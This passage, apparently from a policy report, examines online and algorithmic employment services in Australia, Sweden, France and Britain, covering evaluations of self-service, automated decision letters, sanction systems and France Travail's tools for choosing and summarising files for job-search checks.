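Most participants were content with this. Over 80% of those surveyed preferred online services, and nearly 70% preferred them and felt confident managing their own search. Just over 5% neither wanted to use online services nor felt confident using them. Another 13% felt confident but would still have liked to see someone in person, so people may want human contact for reasons other than a lack of skill.

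The jobseekers mainly praised the service for its convenience. About 76% named the dashboard as the most useful tool, and many searched for jobs on commercial websites and used the government's site only to report what they had done. These jobseekers used the service more to meet the benefit rules quickly than to get advice. That still saves time, and it might be all a warehouse worker with a job starting in seven weeks wants.

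Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and people with disabilities were more worried about the lack of career guidance and feedback on applications. They also left the service more slowly, but that alone does not show that being online held them back, since they may also face greater obstacles with a provider.

### People who stayed online against advice

Many participants did not know about the safeguards. Only 43% knew that they could opt out at any time, and fewer than half had heard of the helplines, though those who called them were mostly satisfied.

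| Out of 1,000 people | Digital skills test | Four-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Completed it | 773 | 291 |
| Were encouraged to move to a provider | 56 | 36 |
| Moved | 15 | about 7 |

On these figures, which are calculated from the rates that Cai and colleagues report, about 41 people stayed online after the skills test had flagged them, and about 29 did so after the review. Some may have been right to stay. They had received a clear prompt and may have preferred an awkward website to an adviser who would monitor them. Others may have missed the message or not known what a provider would offer.

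The people who skipped the checks are a greater worry. The checks were online and the skills test was optional, so people who struggled with the website may have been the least likely to complete them. This could weaken Cai and colleagues' view that the low share of flagged people is a sign that most had good digital skills. The four-month review has no result for 709 of every 1,000 people asked to take it. In a separate survey question about the 12-month limit, 19% said they should have moved to a provider sooner.

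Jobseekers might be in the wrong service because they withheld personal information, as well as because they have poor digital skills. The classification questions cover mental illness, addiction, criminal convictions and violence at home, which many people do not disclose at first. Under the older system, these often came out later in conversation with an adviser, who could have the person reclassified. Considine and colleagues warned before the 2022 rollout that an online service would make early misclassifications last longer. A periodic review can catch some of them, but only if people disclose online what they previously chose to withhold.

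Jobseekers who move to a provider still need digital skills. The Australian parliament's committee on employment services notes in *Service provision and program design* that both branches of Workforce Australia require internet access, and that about 10% of participants in 2022–23 had low digital skills. A provider's staff, though, can record activities for people who are unable to report them.

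### Did it matter that the adviser was gone?

About 60% of participants left benefits or employment services within six months, and about 80% within a year. These rates are weak evidence that the service helped, because it had selected the most employable people and Australian unemployment fell to 3.5% by June 2022, its lowest in almost 50 years.

Cai and colleagues therefore compared online services with providers using the difference-in-differences method. This method compares the change in outcomes among people who moved to the new service with the change among people who faced otherwise similar conditions but did not move. Online service was estimated to lower exits from benefits by 0.3 percentage points and raise exits from employment services by 0.9 points, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The earlier trial had a similar result. According to a summary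 by the policy library APO, the online and comparison groups were equally likely to leave benefits within six months. Among those who left, 91% of the online group and 89% of the comparison group were still off benefits six months later.

Online services also cost less per person, so the department could reasonably call them cost-effective. But the evaluation had no comparison group without any service, so its result does not show whether the website and the advisers both helped people find work, or whether neither made much difference to people who would soon have found a job anyway. In Switzerland, losing a single meeting with a good caseworker lengthened unemployment considerably, but the Swiss study covered a much broader group of jobseekers.

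An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If being online lowered the chance of leaving benefits by ten percentage points for 5% of participants and made no difference to the rest, the average would fall by half a point. The evaluation could not distinguish a difference of 0.9 points from random variation, so it would probably not have detected a half-point fall.

The government now plans to change how it decides who gets digital or personal support. In May 2026 the employment minister, Rishworth, proposed in *Ending one-size-fits-all employment services* a new digital service for people ready to work, two levels of personal support for others, and a new assessment to place people in them. The budget set aside 205.5 million Australian dollars for the digital service and 27.5 million for the assessment. The minister promised that people could be moved when their circumstances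 change. The earlier safeguards formally offered this too, but people had to know about them to use them.

### When a pet dies

Considine and colleagues describe two trade-offs in digital self-service. One is between efficiency and inclusion, since a service that is cheap to provide for most people may shut out those without the skills or equipment to use it. The other is between consistency and personalisation.

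Their example of the second is a jobseeker who fails to meet a requirement because a pet has died. The rules may excuse a "personal crisis", but no list can settle whether a pet's death counts. It probably doesn't if the pet was a recent purchase, but it may well if the jobseeker lives alone and the dog had been her companion for ten years. A rule that excuses both jobseekers, or neither, is consistent but treats two quite different losses as the same.

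The Swedish managers used "equal treatment" to mean consistent treatment, and the caseworkers objected that their clients were not alike. Neither side is right in every case. Advisers don't always respond to circumstances with compassion, as Considine and colleagues acknowledge, and some are indifferent or eager to enforce the rules. A jobseeker with an adviser like that could be better off with software.

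People may nevertheless accept a human decision more readily. Considine and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee (2018) in which people judged decisions that call for human evaluation to be fairer when a person made them, even if the outcome was the same. Perceived fairness matters for trust, but it doesn't show whether a decision is right.

The harm that consistency can do also depends on what the software decides. A jobseeker loses only a minute to a poor job suggestion, which she can ignore, but a mistaken finding that she broke the rules can stop her income. The case for automating advice is therefore much stronger than the case for automating sanctions, and an agency can automate advice alone.

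### Putting people back into the website

An agency can also keep its online service and add support from staff. Australia's employment department began testing this in July 2024. It offered some new users of Workforce Australia Online, chosen at random, six voluntary meetings over four months with employment officers and career coaches based at its contact centre. The rest had the ordinary online service.

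DEWR's *Enhanced Support for Online Participants Trial (Trial C)* (2025) reports a survey of 1,874 people, some of whom had been offered meetings. Of those offered meetings, 68% were satisfied with the overall quality of the service, compared with 57% of the others. The group offered meetings was also more confident about finding jobs they wanted and making a plan, and 23% of them thought the service had improved their chances a lot, compared with 15% of the others. The two groups did not differ greatly in how many had done paid work the week before.

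The gap in satisfaction may be misleading. Only about 15% of those invited answered the survey, and the department did not survey people who had opted out of the trial. More people had opted out of the group offered meetings than out of the comparison group. Suppose 57 of every 100 people in each group were satisfied, but 16 more dissatisfied people per 100 opted out of the group offered meetings. Then 57 of the remaining 84 would be satisfied, or 68%, even though the meetings had made no difference. The survey report does not give the opt-out rates, and a difference that large may be unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap in satisfaction.

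People wrote that they liked having somebody at the meetings who took the time to understand their situation. They disliked getting a different officer each time and waiting up to a month for an appointment, much as the Swedish caseworkers had predicted. Among the people with only the website, 38% said they would like such support. Many people who can manage online would evidently still accept a conversation if offered one.

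### Software that suggests other jobs

Most self-service tools leave it to jobseekers to decide what to look for. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) describes a test of a search engine that gives occupational advice. The researchers worked with a private company that supports jobseekers in Greater Manchester on behalf of the British government. Participants had been unemployed for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability.

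When a jobseeker entered an occupation, the engine added up to ten others to the search, which the jobseeker could remove. These were occupations that people often move to from the first one or that need similar skills. The engine also offered 18 occupations that require no qualifications, for people who had no idea where to start.

In the 2022 version of the study, the researchers randomly assigned 869 people to see these suggestions and 525 to use the same engine without them. Only 800 of the 1,394 searched on the platform. Among those 800, the suggestions raised the share who found a stable job, one lasting at least six months, by three to five percentage points. In the control group, 16% had found one after ten months. After nine months, the suggestions had also raised the share who reached a set level of earnings by three percentage points, from 8%.

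These gains are large for a few lines of text on a screen, but uncertain. They amount to 15 to 25 additional stable jobs among 502 people and are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. When the researchers included everyone who had registered, the effects were slightly smaller and no longer significant. The published version still describes them as positive and large.

All of the benefit seems to have gone to people who had been out of work for more than 18 months, whose chance of a stable job rose by seven percentage points after nine months. This raises doubts about the usual practice of giving software to the most employable jobseekers and caseworkers to the rest. The long-term unemployed may have benefited because they are more willing to consider a new occupation after years of unsuccessful searching, and software can suggest one as well as a person can.

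Belot and colleagues compare their results with an in-person counselling programme in Geneva, which raised employment by a similar amount in its first year and had no effect in the second. The Geneva programme cost 1,000 Swiss francs per person per month for six months and 500 a month after that, or 9,000 francs over a year. The search engine's suggestions cost almost nothing for each additional user. But the British jobseekers were also entitled to regular face-to-face support, whether or not they saw the suggestions. The experiment therefore measured what the software added to that support, and cannot show that the software would have done as well alone.

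It also doesn't show what would happen if every jobseeker received such advice. If the engine recommended the same 18 occupations to thousands of people in one city, many of them would compete for the same jobs.

### Messages for pessimists

The French employment service, France Travail, has tried to match its advice to what holds each person back. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) ran an experiment with 52,465 jobseekers who completed an online survey in October 2023, which asked how likely they were to find work within three months. An algorithm trained on earlier surveys predicted how far each person's forecast would be from the truth, and the researchers divided people into 17,073 "pessimists" and 35,392 "optimists".

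The labels "pessimist" and "optimist" can mislead, because the pessimists in the control group were nearly right. On average they put their chance of finding work at 15.8%, and 18.8% found it. Optimists expected a 59% chance, but only 31% found work. The pessimists differed partly in that they searched for about two hours less a week and expected less benefit from searching more.

At the end of the survey, some people in each group could open a message suggesting four other occupations. Some pessimists could instead open a motivational message, which said that half of all jobseekers search for at least ten hours a week and encouraged them to search more and aim for better-paid jobs. It included a typical wage only for people who were asking for less, to avoid discouraging the others. The control group received a link to the website and a note that they could contact their caseworker.

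The motivational message increased search by 0.9 hours a week and raised the lowest wage people would accept by 1.9%. Among pessimists who had been searching little, the share who found work rose by 2.9 percentage points. Those who had been asking for low wages became 5.3 percentage points more likely to get a job that paid more than their original minimum. These results include the roughly one-third of jobseekers who declined to open a message, so the effect on people who read it was probably larger.

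Suggesting other occupations had less predictable results. Optimists sent 11% more applications to advertised jobs, and 21% more to the suggested occupations, but they were no more likely to find work. Pessimists mostly ignored the suggestions, but the message apparently prompted them to contact employers directly, and they found more jobs as a result, often on fixed-term contracts.

The employment results are the most reliable because they come from official hiring records for the whole sample. The figures for hours and wages come from a follow-up survey with usable answers from less than a quarter of participants, although Crépon and colleagues adjusted for this and checked their method against the official records. They did not try the motivational message on optimists, for fear of making them more overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that the message helped certain pessimists,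 but it does not show that targeting it was better than sending it to everybody.

Similar messages have failed elsewhere. In a German experiment that Crépon and colleagues cite, jobseekers who received information on wages held out for higher pay and took longer to find work. Belot and colleagues mention a large trial in which a website with general job search advice had very small effects or none.

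The French message changed how people searched, but that does not show that it empowered them. Their beliefs about their own chances hardly moved, and Crépon and colleagues think the message altered what people felt they should aim for. That may have been good for them, and they were free to ignore the message, but it did not give them a better understanding of their prospects or more say over what the agency did.

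### Extra help and replaced help

These studies are easy to misread as evidence about replacing caseworkers. What matters is what each comparison group had.

| Study | Comparison group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Belot and colleagues, Britain | A support programme and a search engine | The same, with suggested occupations |
| Crépon and colleagues, France | The usual service | The same, with a short message |
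| DEWR, Australia | A website and a contact centre | The same, with up to six meetings |
| Cai and colleagues, Australia | A provider with advisers | A website and a contact centre instead |

Only the last comparison removed the adviser, and it covered only people the agency had already judged able to manage. The British and French results come from adding digital services to advisers' help, so they don't justify closing offices.

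Even the last comparison does not isolate the effect of meeting in person. The online group lost a regular adviser as well as the chance to meet one in person, and many employment services held their appointments by phone or video during the pandemic anyway. None of the four studies compares remote and in-person versions of the same meeting.

An agency could run that comparison by randomly assigning similar jobseekers to the website alone, the website with regular video meetings, or the website with regular office meetings. Both kinds of meeting would need the same staff, length and purpose. If video meetings worked as well as office meetings, an agency could close the office but keep its advisers. The trial should also include people with weak digital skills and contact them by post or telephone, because an online invitation would miss many of the people for whom the answer matters most.

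## Can jobseekers understand and challenge automated decisions?

A trial of office and video meetings would show which helps people find work, but not whether a jobseeker can get a wrong decision changed. Suppose the warehouse worker's agency sends her on a compulsory course because she scored 0.35, although a former manager has promised her a job. She first has to know that software produced the assessment, because otherwise she may spend the meeting arguing against an opinion her caseworker does not hold. She needs reasons specific to her case, so she can see that nobody considered the promised job. She also has to reach someone who can change the decision. If that person refuses, she needs an appeal that is decided before the course ends.

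A jobseeker who lacks any one of these gets little from the other three. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Half of the people who receive a wrong decision realise that software was involved, a fifth of those can tell from the reasons what went wrong, and half of those reach someone who can change the result. The agency corrects 50 decisions. It could truthfully report that it corrected only 0.25% of its decisions, although 5% were wrong. A low number of successful complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agency makes few mistakes.

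### What Swedish decision letters explain

The Swedish employment service sends jobseekers a formal letter explaining why they may or may not join Rusta och matcha, a programme in which private firms provide job search assistance. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the language of these explanations. It draws on the agency's letter template, training slides and reports, and emails from its staff between 2021 and 2023, but not on a sample of letters sent to jobseekers. It covers the first version of the programme, which ended in April 2023.

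In an example from the training slides, the agency tells a jobseeker that it has compared her information with statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market", and that a supervisor at one of the private providers will help her best. It then names the four factors that contributed most: how long she has been unemployed, her earlier unemployment, her city and her working time.

This jobseeker got a place. When the agency refused someone, it wrote only that the person was close to the job market, or far from it, and so would not get a place. It sent these written reasons only to people who requested them, so those with the most cause to object had to ask before they could find out what to object to.

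Even people who got the full letter could not check much. The agency named "city of residence" as a factor without explaining whether living there had raised or lowered the jobseeker's chances. It did not give her score or the cut-offs, or mention that it sometimes adjusted the cut-offs to meet targets for the number of participants, which depended on its budget. A jobseeker refused as "too near" after such a change would think the decision reflected only her own circumstances.

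The letter also made it unclear who had decided what. Its wording suggested that somebody had considered whether the programme suited the jobseeker, but the software only predicted her chance of finding work. A caseworker signed the letter, and the agency referred to itself as "we", but software had filled in the reasons from a template. The agency told caseworkers not to change those reasons.

Some of the reasons were probably wrong. The template always put time unemployed first, even for people who had been out of work for a long time, for whom it mattered less than their predicted chance of a job. The other three factors came from LIME, which builds a simple model that approximates the complicated one for people similar to the jobseeker and uses the simple model to rank the inputs. LIME can produce different rankings for the same prediction.

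The explanation also covered the prediction rather than the decision. It ranked the factors behind the predicted chance of work, but the agency reached its decision by combining that chance with time unemployed. For example, the agency might refuse a 50-year-old with a 40% chance of a job, who has been unemployed for two weeks, because he is too close to the job market. If his age had considerably lowered his predicted chance, it would appear among the main factors, and he would conclude that his age had made him look employable when it had done the reverse.

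The study contrasts this with a model letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a cut in disability compensation. In it, the agency tells the recipient that he has worked 24 hours a week since January, which is more than half-time, so he no longer qualifies for half compensation. He can reply that he worked fewer hours, or that the hours give a false picture of his health. Jobseekers refused by the employment service had no such fact to dispute.

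These findings concern what jobseekers could have understood from the letters. Jobseekers were not asked how they read them, so the study can't show how many were misled or how many would have objected to a clearer letter. Many people who were "too near" may have been glad to avoid a programme.

Caseworkers could not easily give jobseekers the missing explanation in a meeting. Their screens ranked ten factors behind the score but did not show the score itself. One caseworker told evaluators in 2021 that one "cannot really figure out why one got a particular decision". Carlsson's 2023 study of legal certainty in automated welfare decisions, which the linguistic analysis cites, also found that officials at the agency had trouble understanding individual results. Some called the tool a black box. Legal certainty means, roughly, that people can foresee how an authority will apply the law to them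 and can have its decisions reviewed. Applying one formula to everybody may make decisions more uniform, but a jobseeker can neither foresee nor dispute a result that the official who signs it cannot explain.

### Explanations and accuracy

Sweden's employment agency seems to have gained very little accuracy by accepting a model whose reasons are opaque. The agency's own analysts compared the neural network it was using, which classified 68% of outcomes correctly, with two models that people can read. A linear model, which adds up points for each characteristic, reached 66%. A small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. All three had to select the same number of people.

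With a linear model, the agency could have told a jobseeker that her long unemployment added five points to her estimated need for support, that looking for part-time work added two, and that the good job market where she lived subtracted three. She could then check each item. These points would be the actual calculation, so the agency would not need LIME to approximate how the model reached its estimate.

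Denmark went further and used a decision tree with only five variables. If a jobseeker was not confident of finding a job, the model put the risk of continued unemployment at 83%, regardless of the other variables. It sorted more confident jobseekers by age, earlier employment and migration status. An agency could print the whole model on one page and let each jobseeker trace her own path through it.

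Yet Danish caseworkers told Flügge and colleagues that they struggled to understand what was apparently the same tool. Making a model simple enough to explain does not help if nobody explains it. Openness also has drawbacks. A jobseeker who can see that a pessimistic answer leads to a score of 83% can choose her answer to get the score she wants. A person who learns that the agency rates her a higher risk because her family came from outside the West will understand the decision but may resent it more.

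*Too Far Away from the Job Market* also proposes that jobseekers should be able to ask the software questions, such as what would happen if they moved to Stockholm or took a degree. The answers would help someone contest a decision by showing which facts the result depends on. Using them as career advice is riskier, because the model predicts a person's risk of unemployment, not how much a change would reduce it. The model reflects the fact that people in Stockholm find work more often than people with similar records elsewhere, but moving there might not help a particular jobseeker.

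### When a caseworker's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the rule at issue in the Austrian litigation, lets a country allow solely automated decisions by law. That law must protect the people affected, for example by giving them the right to have a person review the result. If a caseworker actually makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the agency must still have a legal basis for using the data, use no more data than it needs, and tell people how it uses their data.

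In early November 2026, Sweden's data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), announced an inspection of the tool that helps to decide who joins Rusta och matcha. According to Kollega, IMY will examine whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it amounts to automated decision-making, and whether jobseekers have learned how the agency uses their data. In IMY's press release, quoted in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026), head of unit Linn Sandmark stresses that jobseekers should understand how an authority uses their data in cases that greatly affect their lives.

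IMY acted after tips from the public and media reports. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that jobseekers do not find out that the tool has profiled them, that caseworkers do not know how it works, and that lawyers at the agency had resigned in protest. The first claim seems to conflict with the older letter template, which did mention statistics. Both could be true, since people who were refused got written reasons only on request and the agency may have changed its letters since 2023. Even a jobseeker who reads that she was compared "with statistics" may not realise that software proposed the decision.

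The inspection was due to begin on 24 November with a full-day meeting. *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that the agency would have to demonstrate the live system, with technicians, lawyers and managers available to answer questions. IMY planned to interview caseworkers by video in the following weeks, so its findings will take longer. These interviews matter because the agency's guidelines can show only what caseworkers are allowed to do, not what they do in practice.

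In Rambjer's data for 2022, whether a recommendation was binding seems to have depended on which way it went. None of the roughly 124,000 people whom the tool recommended for something else got job search assistance, which would have needed a committee's approval. Some caseworkers told evaluators that they were reluctant to ask because the committee rarely agreed. So a recommendation against a place was in practice final. But of the 7,068 people whom the tool recommended for job search assistance, fewer than a third started it. Some of the others had probably found work first, but caseworkers did not treat a positive recommendation as binding.

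A caseworker could therefore overrule the software to refuse a jobseeker, but not to accept one. European judges assessed credit scores by how heavily the decision-maker draws on the score. By that test, the refusals look much more like automated decisions than the acceptances do. The agency gave reasons for refusals only on request.

Discretion would have helped in some of these cases. A caseworker who learned in the meeting that a "near" jobseeker was about to lose his home could see that the recommendation was wrong but had no practical way to act on it. Swedish caseworkers have been free to override recommendations in every direction since April 2023, so IMY is inspecting a less rigid arrangement. But Poland's caseworkers were also formally free to override recommendations and hardly ever did so. To judge whether Swedish caseworkers now really decide, IMY would need to know how often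 they depart from a refusal and how much work this takes.

### Two versions of one decision

Decisions that people make can be just as hard to challenge. In June 2026 the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), who supervises Swedish public authorities, severely criticised the same employment service for keeping two versions of some of its decisions. According to JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt* (2026), the practice had gone on for at least 25 years and had begun long before the profiling tool existed.

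In the agency's older case management system, every decision, including decisions to assign people to labour market programmes or remove them, existed in two versions. The agency sent one version to the jobseeker and filed the other. The two could differ on conditions, benefits and the rules that applied. The agency could not easily retrieve the version it had sent. If somebody asked for a copy of the decision, the agency handed over the filed version without mentioning the other.

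Even the filed version of a decision could change, because when staff printed an old decision, the system could insert the person's current address instead of their address at the time of the decision. The address determines the outcome in some cases, so the printed decision could no longer match the facts it was based on.

The newer system was supposed to produce only one version of each decision. But in reviews of one kind of subsidised job, its automatic decisions were so defective that staff had to write a second decision by hand. The agency then sent out both, announcing a new end date for the subsidy in the first and telling the employer in the second that it would no longer get the subsidy at all. The first did not always include the full reasons.

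The untidy filing mattered because a person who appeals has to show what the authority decided, and JO found that the agency itself seemed unsure which document was the decision. The ombudsman had commented several times on what the agency told people about their benefits when it assigned them to programmes, and he later discovered that he had been reading the internal versions. A jobseeker was unlikely to notice the problem when even the ombudsman, who had a constitutional right to see the documents, did not get the right ones.

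Ordinary software caused most of these problems, and none of them involved a prediction or a score. JO concluded that the design of the computer systems governed how the agency worked, when the law should have governed both. He had repeatedly criticised the agency for poor written reasons that stemmed from the same systems. If an agency withdrew its profiling tool but kept these systems, its decisions would be no easier to contest.

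### Sanctions by points in Australia

Mistakes harm jobseekers most when they stop a payment, because a person without benefits may fall behind on rent. Wrongly refusing someone a course is less serious, since they can still look for work without it. Since July 2018, Australia has applied most of its sanctions on jobseekers through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which combines automatic steps with checks by people.

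| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The jobseeker misses a requirement, such as an appointment or a report on job applications | The payment stops until she puts this right, and she gets a demerit point unless she had a valid reason |
| She collects three points within six months | Her provider, or the contact centre if she is online, reviews whether her requirements suit her |
| She collects five points within six months | Services Australia, which pays benefits, makes its own assessment; if it finds that she could have complied, she enters a "penalty zone" |
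| First failure in the penalty zone without a reasonable excuse | She loses half of a fortnight's payment |
| Second failure | She loses the whole fortnight's payment |
| Third failure | Her payment ends, and she can't receive it again for four weeks |

A suspension can take effect before anyone has heard the jobseeker's explanation, and the two human reviews come only after the third and fifth points. Services Australia normally pays the suspended money once she has put things right, but the delay can still harm her if rent falls due in the meantime. She also has to act quickly, which is hardest for people who are ill or who rarely look at the website.

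The most serious fault was at the other end of the sequence. Until 2022, officials had to cancel a person's payment after the final failure. Parliament then changed the law so that they had to consider the person's circumstances first and could decide not to cancel, but the agencies did not change the process to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments without this consideration between April 2022 and July 2024.

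The statute gave officials discretion that should have let them catch a harsh cancellation here, but the process gave them no point at which to use it. The Polish failure was different, because caseworkers there had a way to disagree but found it too much trouble.

Better notice and reasons would hardly have helped these 964 people. If one of them had received a clear letter listing each missed requirement with its date, and she had in fact missed them, she would have found nothing to correct. The error was an omission, which she could have spotted only if she had known that the law had changed. The cancellations averaged about 36 a month across the country, probably too few for any single office to see a pattern. Finding the error took people who could compare the process with the law and then look at all the cases together.

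The employment department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, which removed the largest penalty. But it continued to suspend payments, the step that involves the least human judgement and affects far more people.

### Choosing whom to check in France

Software can also affect sanctions without imposing them. In July 2026 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net disclosed a document about an algorithm that France Travail was testing to decide whose job search to check first. *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that the agency trained the algorithm on 60,000 past checks and that it sorts files by 26 criteria. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the agency had tried it on 7,000 files. If the algorithm is used generally, it could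 score more than six million people every month.

France Travail's algorithm selects jobseekers' files for checks but does not impose sanctions. Martin (2026), in *France Travail : un nouvel algorithme pour traquer les demandeurs d’emploi « suspects »*, describes a daily list of files sent to specialist inspectors. They examine each case, so they can clear a jobseeker who was wrongly selected.

The number of selected people who would have to be cleared depends on how common real failures are. Pillon, Sigalo Santos and Vivès, who have studied French inspectors since late 2020, found in *Contrôler les chômeur·ses pour atteindre le plein emploi ?* (2024) that the great majority of the people inspectors deal with are looking for work. If 15 of every 100 people would fail a random check, and the algorithm doubled this rate among those it selected, that would be a good result for such a tool, but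 70 of every 100 people on the list would still have done nothing wrong.

An inspector can decide not to sanction these 70 jobseekers, but they still have to go through the check, which may mean finding old emails and explaining gaps in their applications. A jobseeker who is not sanctioned has no decision to appeal, so she is unlikely ever to learn why the agency chose to check her, or why it chooses her again next year.

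Critics of the tool object to bias and secrecy, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026). The training data give some grounds for the worry about bias. The algorithm can learn only from the people the agency chose to check and from inspectors' findings about them. If inspectors judged one group more severely, the algorithm will rate that group as more suspicious. It will then send more people from that group to the same inspectors, whose findings may seem to confirm the rating. Trade unions say the tool gives priority to checking people who have just registered after leaving a job by agreement with their employer. Outsiders cannot check without the data whether this reflects a real difference in job search or a habit of past inspectors.

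France Travail could easily test this by adding randomly chosen files to the daily list without marking them as random. If inspectors found fault with these files nearly as often as with those the algorithm selected, the algorithm would be adding little. The random files would also provide less distorted data for training the next version, though the data would still reflect the inspectors' prejudices.

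Checks on jobseekers were hardly transparent before the algorithm. When Pillon and colleagues wrote in 2024, France Travail had just published its figures on checks for the first time in six years. The agency already selects some people at random and others because they belong to a group it has decided to examine, such as cross-border workers or people in intermittent or insecure work. A jobseeker selected by an official may know as little about the reason as one selected by an algorithm. But an algorithm that scores everyone each month can put many more people under suspicion without explanation.

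### A summary in place of the file

A second French tool would play a more direct part in the inspector's judgement. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) describes it from a presentation that the agency's managers gave to its AI ethics committee in June 2026. Generative software would read the file of a jobseeker being checked, including interview reports and details of her work and personal life, and give the inspector a summary with "points of attention" to help prepare the conclusions. At first it would not start checks or contact jobseekers.

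France Travail expects the time saved to help it reach 1.5 million checks in 2027 with the same number of staff. La Quadrature du Net calculates that this is 400,000 more than in 2026, an increase of 36%. (Martin's current figure of about 500,000 a year would make it a tripling, but La Quadrature had internal documents for 2026.) With the same staff, a check that took an hour would have to take about 44 minutes. Inspectors can examine each case as carefully as before if the software saves 16 minutes of routine reading, but if it saves ten, they will have six fewer minutes to use their judgement.

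La Quadrature predicts that inspectors will end up only approving sanctions. It also reads the agency's aim of "systematisation" by 2030 as a plan to automate the whole process, from choosing people to questioning them by email or text message, and it wants the project withdrawn. The stated aims, which include "continuous" checking, support part of this reading. The group also forecasts that the software will one day close cases or refer them for sanctions by itself, which the first stage does not allow.

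The first stage matters for a jobseeker who wants to object. Suppose her file contains a note that her son was in hospital in March, but the summary mentions only that she sent no applications that month. An inspector with time might open the file and find the note, but one with a target to meet might not. The sanction letter would carry the inspector's name, so the jobseeker would need to see both the summary and the file to show where the mistake arose. An agency could make this easier by sending her the summary before the inspector decides and asking her what is missing.

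A jobseeker's objection to an automated decision would concern only her own case. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model that flagged people for fraud investigations after the country's data protection authority, IMY, intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated the model in 2024, and IMY took up the matter in June 2025. A person flagged by the model could at best have proved that she was not cheating. To show that it flagged some groups too often, she would have needed data on thousands of other people.
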